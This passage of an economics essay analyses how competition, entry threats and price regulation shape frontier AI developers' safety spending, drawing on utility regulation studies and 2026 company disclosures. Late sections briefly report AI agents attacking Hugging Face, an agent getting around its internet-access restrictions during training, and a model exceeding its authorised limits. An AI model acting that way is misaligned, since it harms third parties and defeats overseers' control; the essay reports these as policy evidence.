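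Korinek and Vipra nevertheless saw strong forces pushing the market towards concentration. Each generation of models costs more to train, so the market can support fewer developers unless revenue grows as quickly. Newcomers have to pay extra to hire researchers away from the leaders. The leader can also use its best model to develop the next one faster, so its lead may grow. Online platforms went through years of entry and heavy losses before a few firms came to dominate, and AI may follow the same course.

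The OECD's figures show no such shake-out by April 2026. But they come from a market in which several strong firms already compete, so they are weaker evidence of how easily a newcomer could challenge a single dominant firm. A merger between two leading developers would remove one of the firms best able to challenge the other.

### What the threat does to safety

A threat of entry, like actual competition, should protect safety that customers can see. But the decline in airlines' punctuality suggests that this protection is weaker when customers care more about price.

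The threat of entry can make hidden faults more likely. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm stays honest because it would lose its premium over cost if it cheated, but in a perfectly contestable market newcomers would compete that premium away. A hit-and-run entrant also has little reason to avoid faults that customers will discover only after it has left. Buyers who understand this will trust the incumbent more than a newcomer, which preserves the incumbent's premium but means the market is no longer perfectly contestable.

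The threat of entry may leave outsiders with no protection at all. Suppose the monopolist in the hit-and-run example adds the $5 check against misuse that no buyer values. It would have to charge $80 to cover its costs, and a newcomer without the check could charge $79 and take all its customers. A monopolist safe from entry could add the check, charge $82.50 and still make about $6 million a year. A law requiring every seller to include the check would remove the newcomer's advantage, and the incumbent could then keep the check and charge $80.

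The threat of entry also lowers continuation value. In the example of early replacement, a precaution that cuts the chance of ruin by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $35 million to a developer safe from entry, but only $14.5 million to one that has to keep newcomers out. If the precaution cost $20 million, only the developer safe from entry would take it.

A developer can train models more often without testing them less. In Stiglitz's model, a monopolist deters entry by having a new plant ready and leaving it idle until the old one wears out. A dominant developer could likewise finish a model seven months early and use the time to test it. But potential entrants would have to believe that the model existed, and the developer would have to resist releasing it early for the extra revenue.

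Some precautions make entry harder. The OECD cites Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of how early access for selected companies can discourage switching and give the developer an undue advantage. Korinek and Vipra suggest keeping the market open by making leading developers share research and by encouraging open models. But they warn that publishing a model for anyone to download would no longer be acceptable if it posed severe safety risks.

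### Monopolist or racer

Whether a dominant developer behaves like a monopolist or a racer depends largely on how far behind the nearest challenger is. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of ruin by 0.1 percentage points, but would raise the chance that a newcomer overtakes the developer by p. If the newcomer would then take half of the developer's value, testing is worthwhile only if

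0.5 × p < 0.1 per cent,

so p must be below 0.2 per cent. A developer whose nearest challenger is two years behind could probably meet that condition and would have time to test, like a monopolist. If challengers were only a few months behind, it would have much the same reason to hurry as if they were already selling to its customers.

The developer may also be able to wait until a challenger appears before responding. It can cut its price overnight, so it has little reason to do so in advance, although the airlines did. Training a better model takes months, so it has to start that earlier. It would probably notice a challenger buying billions of dollars' worth of chips, and until then it could take its time over testing. But a small team with a much cheaper training method could arrive without warning, and a developer that feared this might never feel safe enough to slow down.

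The lead now changes every few months, so a firm that became dominant would probably still have close challengers and behave as if it were in a race. If it used its own models to pull years ahead, it could test new models for longer without losing its lead, but customers would have less power to make it do so.

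## Price regulation and the service quality of a monopoly

If no challenger is close enough to restrain a dominant developer, a government could cap the developer's prices, as many governments do with water and electricity companies. The cap would also change what the developer gains from spending on safety.

Under rate-of-return regulation, a monopolist may charge enough to recover its running costs and earn a set return on its capital, the money it has invested in lasting assets. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes the American version, in which utilities recover only costs they incurred prudently and the capital that earns the return is called the rate base. Under a price cap, the regulator sets a maximum price for several years, and the firm keeps whatever it saves in that time. A cap therefore discourages managerial slack more than rate-of-return regulation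 does.

Rate-of-return regulation and price caps are less distinct in practice. As an article on FindLaw explains, regulators usually apply a rate-of-return rule by setting prices they expect to produce the allowed return. Until the next review, the firm can therefore profit from cutting costs much as it would under a cap.

### What each regime rewards

Suppose a monopolist's price is capped at $10 and its unit cost is $6. A quality improvement would cost $300 and bring in 50 extra sales. The firm would earn $4 on each, or $200 in total, so it declines. Without the cap, it could also have raised its price by the amount the marginal buyer valued the improvement. A tighter cap weakens the incentive further. At a price of $8, the firm would earn only $100 on the extra sales.

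English hospitals improved under fixed prices because patients could choose between them. If the firm in the example had rivals and the improvement won another 50 customers from them, it would earn $400 and go ahead.

Now suppose the regulator uses rate-of-return regulation and the $300 pays for equipment. The regulator allows a return of 10 per cent a year, while investors require 8 per cent. Ignoring depreciation, the firm collects $30 a year from customers, owes investors $24 and gains $6, so it accepts. If the $300 paid for staff instead, the firm would recover the money but gain nothing. If the allowed return were only 7 per cent, the firm would lose $3 a year on the equipment, so it would decline.

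In both regimes, the firm can make the wrong choice for its existing customers. The capped firm declines the improvement even if they value it at $1,000, and the other firm buys the equipment even if they value it at $50.

*Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) finds that when a monopolist sells several versions of a product, a price ceiling raises the quality of what less demanding customers buy and lowers the quality of what demanding ones buy. A ceiling on the expensive version's price gives Mussa and Rosen's monopolist less reason to degrade the cheap one. In the earlier example with three buyers, a ceiling of 6 would raise the cheap version's quality from 1.5 to about 1.6 and lower the expensive version's from 3 to about 2.5. A cap on the price of an AI developer's best model could therefore make that model worse.

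### Too much capital

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that a firm under rate-of-return regulation uses too much capital. Let R be revenue, N the number of staff, w their wage, K capital, r the cost of capital and s the allowed return, which is higher than r. The firm maximises its profit, R − wN − rK, but must keep

(R − wN) / K ≤ s.

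An unregulated firm would go on replacing staff with capital until the ratio of their marginal products, the extra output from one more unit of each, equalled r/w. The regulated firm continues until the ratio is

(r − a) / w, where a = λ(s − r) / (1 − λ).

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm would gain from a looser limit. The firm behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is by the amount a, because each extra dollar of capital also entitles it to more profit.

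The table compares two ways of providing the same protection, with invented figures in millions of dollars.

| | Mostly equipment | Mostly staff |
|---|---|---|
| Capital invested | 1,000 | 400 |
| Yearly cost of capital at 8% | 80 | 32 |
| Yearly cost of staff | 20 | 50 |
| Total yearly cost | 100 | 82 |
| Firm's gain from a 10% return | 20 | 8 |
| Yearly charge to customers | 120 | 90 |

The firm chooses the equipment even though it costs $18 million more a year. Averch and Johnson, who applied their theory to American telephone and telegraph companies, added that such a firm may expand into another regulated market at a loss and drive out competitors with lower costs. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) cites four studies from the 1970s that found evidence of excess capital at electric utilities. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* describes the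 industry's current rules as "spend more, make more".

This bias toward capital can be useful when a monopolist would otherwise supply too little quality and the regulator can't tell how much to require. Spence therefore suggested that rate-of-return regulation might have advantages, since it encourages quality that requires capital. Besanko (1988), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety*, found that under plausible conditions this regulation raises quality for every customer, though some get more quality than is worth its cost. But if the low-quality version needs more capital, the bias lowers quality.

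### Telephones, power cuts and reactors

American regulators moved many telephone companies from rate-of-return regulation to incentive regulation, which let them keep some or all of their savings. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, studied the effects on service quality between 1991 and 2002. Under incentive regulation, companies installed new lines faster, received fewer reports of faults and had more satisfied customers. But they kept fewer of their installation appointments and took longer to fix reported faults. Newer equipment may have prevented faults while companies saved money on technicians, though the study doesn't establish this.

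An earlier review, *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003), also found that some aspects of service improved and others deteriorated. The evidence from electricity is less favourable to caps. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) found that power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation unless quality standards accompanied it. In Ontario, reliability declined over ten years of incentive regulation, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009), although bad weather or ageing equipment can also make power cuts more common. *Regulating Service Quality* (Sappington, 2005) surveys the tools that regulators use to secure quality in electricity, water and telecommunications, including minimum standards, rewards and penalties.

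Nuclear power is a test with much higher stakes. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014) concludes more cautiously that safety did not decline and may have improved.

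The reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, so the new owners don't seem to have made them safer by running them less. Selling at market prices gave managers a reason to avoid incidents, because a plant earns no revenue while it is shut. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 a day. A utility under rate-of-return regulation can often pass much of that loss on to customers.

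The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised safety at both groups of plants throughout, so Hausman's result doesn't show that markets can replace safety rules. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, so the data can show whether minor incidents became rarer but not whether the chance of a meltdown fell.

### Penalties for water companies

Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, combines elements of both regimes. It caps charges for five years at a time, allows a return on capital, and adjusts bills when a company misses or exceeds its performance targets. Under its draft decisions for 2025–26, penalties would take a net £240 million off bills by 2029–30, according to LBC's *Water firms set to return £240m to customers by 2030*. Yorkshire Water would lose £75 million and Thames Water £46 million in April 2027, while better performers such as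 Severn Trent would receive payments. For many customers, the extra £3.4 billion that Ofwat plans to let companies charge will outweigh these reductions.

Water companies have improved most clearly where failures affect customers directly. They have cut sewer flooding inside homes and businesses by 43 per cent in recent years and reduced interruptions to supply, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance*. Yet regulators counted 2,991 pollution incidents in 2025, 84 of them serious. Ofwat also penalises companies for missing environmental targets, but this incentive may be too weak. Although bills have risen by about 34 per cent in 18 months, CCW, the consumer watchdog, reports that many people have noticed no improvement in service.

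Larger fines may not improve service, because a fine on a company as indebted as Thames Water could use up money it needs for repairs. The parliamentary Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) calls instead for faster intervention at failing companies and a real threat of special administration, in which an administrator takes over the company while it continues to supply water. Britain also penalises managers personally. The heads of four companies with the lowest environmental rating will automatically lose their bonuses, according to LBC's *'People are sick of excuses'*.

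### A regulated AI monopoly

Suppose that a single frontier developer remains and a regulator controls its prices. The regime would affect each kind of safety spending differently.

| Safety input | Rate-of-return regulation | Price cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that the developer owns | Recovers the cost and earns a return | Pays out of profit |
| Rented chips | Recovers the cost only | Pays out of profit |
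| Safety researchers and outside testers | Recovers the cost only | Pays out of profit |
| Delay before release | Depends on when the model enters the rate base | Loses sales |

Rate-of-return regulation would favour safety methods that need a lot of computing power, such as using one AI model to check every answer another gives, over slower work by human testers. It would also reward the developer for buying chips for any purpose, and the chips used to test one model can train a more capable one. This bias, which Spence thought might improve quality, could therefore speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. A regulator could allow a higher return only on chips reserved for safety, but it would have to check how the developer used them.

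Under price regulation, the cost to a developer of delaying a model's release depends on an accounting rule. American utilities traditionally earn a return only on assets that already serve customers. If a regulator treated a $10 billion model this way, each month of extra testing would cost the developer about $67 million in payments to investors, with no revenue from the model to cover them. If the regulator let the developer add that amount to the rate base and recover it later, extra testing would cost it little or nothing.

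Regulators could also make customers pay to protect outsiders, even if no customer wants that protection. In the earlier example of hit-and-run entry, the monopolist covers its costs at a price of $70, or $80 if it adds the $5 check against misuse. Under a fixed cap of $70, it would lose $150 million a year if it added the check. A rate-of-return regulator could approve the check as a prudent expense and raise the price to $80. A regulator that uses a price cap could achieve the same result by raising the cap and requiring the check.

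But a regulator that removes monopoly rent also lowers the developer's continuation value. If tight price regulation reduced a monopolist's value from $2.8 trillion to $300 billion, the firm would no longer take the $1 billion precaution in the earlier example unless it could pass the cost on to customers.

For everyday failures, the regulator could use penalties like Ofwat's. It could measure outages, data leaks, wrong answers to a fixed set of questions and how long the developer takes to fix reported faults. The developer would then have a reason to train its models on similar questions and to neglect whatever the regulator didn't measure. Changing the questions often and keeping them secret would help.

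Penalties work much less well for rare catastrophes. If a developer reduces outages from 100 a year to 80, the regulator can see the improvement within a year, and with a fine of $1 million per outage, the developer saves $20 million a year. But if a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe and a careless one has a 0.2 per cent chance, their chances of getting through ten years without a catastrophe are 99 and 98 per cent. A regulator that judged them by results would almost certainly treat them alike.

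No fine after a catastrophe could make up for this, because the harm could exceed the developer's entire value. A similar problem arises with nuclear operators. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined safety incentives under the Price-Anderson Act, which then required about $660 million of cover and capped liability for an accident that could do far more damage.

Regulators can penalise firms for warning signs instead of waiting for harm. Inspectors judge drinking water by testing it for contamination, and 99.97 per cent of tests in England and Wales meet the standard. An AI regulator could similarly penalise a developer for skipping a required test or letting an agent escape its test environment. But scientists know which contaminants make people ill, whereas nobody knows how well current tests predict an AI catastrophe. Fines for near misses could also tempt a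 developer to hide them, so the regulator would need its own access to the developer's records.

### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Several writers have proposed regulating AI developers as utilities, though not always by controlling prices. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares the most general AI models to electricity infrastructure. It opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. That danger warrants safety requirements, since a lower price would not reduce it and might give more people access.

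OpenAI's Altman has predicted that "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" (quoted in Sitaraman, 2026). In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman argues that utility law was never a single set of rules. It has covered railways, banks and even blacksmiths, usually because many other activities depended on them and competition worked poorly. Lawmakers have used it to prevent high prices, poor service and discrimination between similar customers, and to help industries grow.

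Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed tools such as separating businesses at different stages of AI production and requiring equal treatment of customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose barring developers from using price, speed or quality to hold back companies that build on their models and compete with the developers' own applications. Price control makes such a rule more important. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Quality of Service* explains that a firm that sells access to its rivals can save money by giving them worse service, which also weakens them as competitors.

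Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) makes a more radical proposal, which is to split each company in two if investors abandon them. Public research laboratories would develop new models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers under strict rules on fees and investment. The utilities would be rewarded for owning more chips, but they would not decide whether to build a more capable model. Congress might still have its own reasons to rush development.

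Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the premise of these proposals, that AI is a market one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. They argue that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments in which models can learn by doing, rather than to collect the most data. They also think some market power encourages innovation, so intervention could eventually raise prices and lower quality. Several developers currently compete at the frontier, which supports the first argument, but consolidation could change that. The second argument is less certain because the evidence on how competition affects innovation is mixed.

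A regulator would also struggle to keep price controls up to date for AI. Quality-adjusted prices have been falling by about half each year, so a five-year cap could lose all effect within months. If a monopolist then stopped cutting its prices, the regulator would have no competitors' prices from which to judge how far they should have fallen.

Developers might welcome regulation because it would protect them from competitors. The Times Leader editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* suggests this may be why executives called for controls in September 2026, and compares them to a power company defending its monopoly. Phenomenal World (2026) recounts a precedent from 1910, when the electricity magnate Samuel Insull argued that utilities must accept "the obligations of monopoly" to prevent cities from taking them over. Sitaraman replies that utility law can benefit businesses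 and still curb their power, so a developer's support for regulation doesn't prove that the rules would be weak. But utility owners later built pyramids of holding companies that state regulators couldn't control. An AI developer could similarly move its chips to an unregulated sister company and pay it an inflated rent, which the regulator might let the developer recover from customers.

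## What frontier developers have spent and promised under competition

Utility regulators can order a company to open its accounts, but nobody has comparable access to frontier developers. By December 2026, no developer had published figures over time for the staff, computing power or money it devoted to safety. Outsiders therefore cannot compare developers' safety spending or check whether it fell as competition grew. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from scattered disclosures, written promises, outside ratings and how developers reacted when their own AI agents misbehaved in 2026.

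### One week of computing power

Anthropic has disclosed the most. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. Both figures are probably too low, because Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Anthropic also acknowledges the limitation that some safety research depends more on expert staff than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead describes the figures as computing power for safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety research.

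Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, the amount was about $360 million, or 2 per cent of revenue. The true figure could be quite different, since the sample week fell outside those six months and the estimate leaves out salaries.

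That sum is less than 0.3 per cent of the funds Anthropic had on hand, so a shortage of money can't explain why it wasn't larger. A shortage of chips might, because Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it can supply. Based on the figures in Tom's Hardware, each dollar spent on computing power for customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, or about $5.50 after partners' fees and marketing. At that rate, the chips that Anthropic used for safety could have earned it about $2 billion. This is an average, and the next customer might have paid less, but it suggests that safety work costs several times what the chips cost once lost revenue is counted.

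The same figures show how hard it is to measure a developer's market power. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. If that cost is close to marginal cost, Anthropic's Lerner index rose from 0.12 to 0.85. But when every chip is in use, serving one more customer means turning another away, so marginal cost is higher than the bill for chips. Scarce chips could have raised Anthropic's margin even if competition was as strong as before.

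High margins have not yet given Anthropic a steady profit. It made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, so the first quarter's loss was about $1.7 billion. The amended prospectus shows an operating loss for the third quarter, but an adjusted measure that Mowshowitz cites from Bloomberg shows a profit margin of 11 per cent. With quarterly safety figures, economists could check whether safety spending rises and falls with profit. This may eventually become possible, since Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly.

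Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company told investors that the returns on this spending were unclear and that safety competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. OpenAI has filed only a confidential prospectus and has postponed its listing beyond 2026. Google and Meta publish accounts for much larger businesses and do not list AI safety as a separate item.

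Outside estimates don't supply the missing figures on safety. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research and for serving customers, but its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has no category for safety work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly test scores, may not show whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety, and they propose measurements that developers could report. Unless developers agree on a method, 6 per cent at one company may not be comparable with 6 per cent at another.

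In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team broke up in May 2024 after its two leaders resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share going to safety would have shrunk as the company grew, since a fifth of its 2023 supply is 2 per cent of a supply ten times as large. Competition for customers may have drawn the chips away, but the team's leaders had also been in conflict with the company's management, which is another plausible explanation.

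### Promises with an exit

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. It said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed and that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

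A safety promise that depends on rivals' safeguards becomes weaker as the number of developers grows. Suppose each rival has a 10 per cent chance per year of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards. The chance that OpenAI is allowed to relax its own safeguards that year is then 10 per cent with one rival and 41 per cent with five independent rivals, although OpenAI might decide not to relax them.

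Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Consolidation could make such a lead more likely if Anthropic became dominant, but a merger between two of its rivals could prevent one by creating a stronger competitor.

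The new version relies more on disclosure, through published reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that "we also aim to subject Risk Reports to review by credible, independent external parties". This is an aim, which is easier to abandon than a commitment, and the copy of the policy online in August still had the same wording.

Expert reviewers concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Large advertising profits did not prevent Google and Meta from doing so.

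Competition could explain the four similar retreats, but the developers also had a legal reason to promise less. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has allowed the state to fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published safety frameworks. Anthropic mentions in its policy that the document may serve some regulatory requirements. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise may make the promise vaguer, whatever its competitors do. Developers also have a motive to blame competition for decisions they would have made anyway.

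Anthropic has suggested that how it divides its computing power also depends on its rivals. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. It did not specify how much or in which direction, but a slower race would presumably free some chips for safety. Its prospectus suggests the opposite incentive while the race continues. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve themselves, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

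Anthropic made one promise that did not depend on its rivals when it committed in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Altman soon pledged to do the same, as the "race to the top" argument predicts. But evaluators who only observe and report need not delay a model. Developers seem more willing to make unconditional promises about inspection, as they also did in the White House Accord, than about the pace of development.

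### Pauses in the middle of a race

The developers acted more cautiously in 2026 than these policies would suggest. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It then imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

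In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

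All of this happened while developers were actively competing. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. The pauses are therefore evidence against the simplest race models, in which no developer would slow down alone. The pauses were also short. Mowshowitz, writing after Anthropic's prospectus appeared in late October, was already looking ahead to version 6.2 of OpenAI's model.

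Incidents may matter because they change what a developer believes about risk. In an earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer 0.5 per cent of its value, so it would not wait for a test that reduced the chance of ruin by only 0.1 percentage points. If an attack by its own agents convinced it that the same delay would reduce that chance by 1 percentage point, it would wait, even if nothing about its rivals had changed. This explanation fits the timing of OpenAI's pauses, each of which followed an incident the company had discovered.

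Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express. No attack is known to have prompted the delay, which makes it stronger evidence of voluntary caution than a pause after an attack. But Anthropic was using the prospectus to sell shares in itself as a safety-conscious company, and outsiders can't tell how much the delay cost.

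Regulation had a clear effect in one case. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the US government had by 12 June blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, citing national security, and it lifted the ban on 30 June. Anthropic had chosen to limit the model's release in April, but the government imposed this ban. No regulator is known to have ordered the pauses of August and September, though the developers may have hoped to avoid stricter rules by acting first.

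The influence of liability is harder to see. Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company also expects it may have to withdraw or retrain models after safety incidents "at significant expense", according to the filing as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that fear of lawsuits caused any particular pause. Courts can make a developer pay. In July, one approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, though that case concerned copyright, not an accident.

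A few large customers could press Anthropic for better safeguards or fewer refusals, since two of them provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and many of its largest clients have no long-term contract. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). If it enforced those terms perfectly, it could lose between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33 billion. Many of these customers are probably rival developers that train their models on Claude's answers, so much of this revenue may have little to do with dangerous misuse.

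As a customer, the US government wanted fewer limits on the use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic opposed their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration moved to restrict the company's government business. A court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. A monopolist might have had more power to insist on its limits, because the government could not have turned to another leading developer.

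### Do richer developers rate higher?

If rents pay for safety, developers that belong to very profitable companies should be safer. In 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion and Meta made about $60 billion, both mostly from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI have depended on investors to cover their losses.

The best-known comparison of developers' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. The table gives some of the grades for the five American developers.

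| Developer | Rank among nine | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety | Owner's main other business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | B− | B | D+ | None |
| OpenAI | 2 | C+ | C | D+ | None |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | C | C− | D | Advertising |
| Meta | 4 | C− | D+ | F | Advertising |
| xAI | 7 | D | F | F | Rockets and satellites |

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the two developers with the largest profits from other businesses rank below the two that relied on investors, but the gaps near the top are small. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4. If the top four ranks were assigned at random, the two investor-funded developers would come first and second one time in six.

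Including all nine developers reverses the result. Alibaba, which has a large online shopping business, came sixth. Google, Meta and Alibaba have an average rank of 4.3, while the other six average 5.3, so the richer companies now look safer. But xAI belongs to SpaceX, which has its own large business. If xAI also counts as having a rich parent, both groups average exactly 5. The result depends on how one company is classified, so these rankings can't show whether rents improve safety.

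The grades also partly measure openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and four developers, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey. Mistral, which makes open-weight models, objected that the method doesn't suit its approach. A company that spends heavily on safety but publishes little could receive a worse grade than one that spends little but explains its plans well.

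Good grades also don't mean that a developer will avoid serious accidents. Reviewers ranked OpenAI second on 7 July, and its agents began their attack on Hugging Face four days later. The attack doesn't prove that OpenAI's precautions were worse than those of lower-ranked developers, because its models may have been capable of more damage.

Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of the lasting differences between companies. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the index, but it had already been earning large advertising profits for years. xAI fell from fourth to seventh after SpaceX bought it in February 2026, so a richer owner did not bring it a better rating. Neither change supports the idea that rents lead to safety, but two companies' movements in a ranking are weak evidence, partly because a company's rank can change when other companies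 get better or worse.

Beliefs may also explain Anthropic's lead. Its founders set up the company in 2021 to make AI safer, and researchers who share that aim have a reason to work there. The founders might have spent more on safety than their rivals whether the company was rich or poor. Founder control alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters after its listing and Mark Zuckerberg also has a majority at Meta, but Anthropic ranks first and Meta fourth.

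All these developers also compete in the same market, so an increase in rivalry affects them all at once, as do new laws, better models and public alarm. That leaves no unaffected group to compare them with. Economists could study the effects of competition on hospitals and garages because some had many nearby competitors and others had few. A merger between two frontier developers would allow a before-and-after comparison, but only if the companies had published consistent safety figures for several years beforehand.
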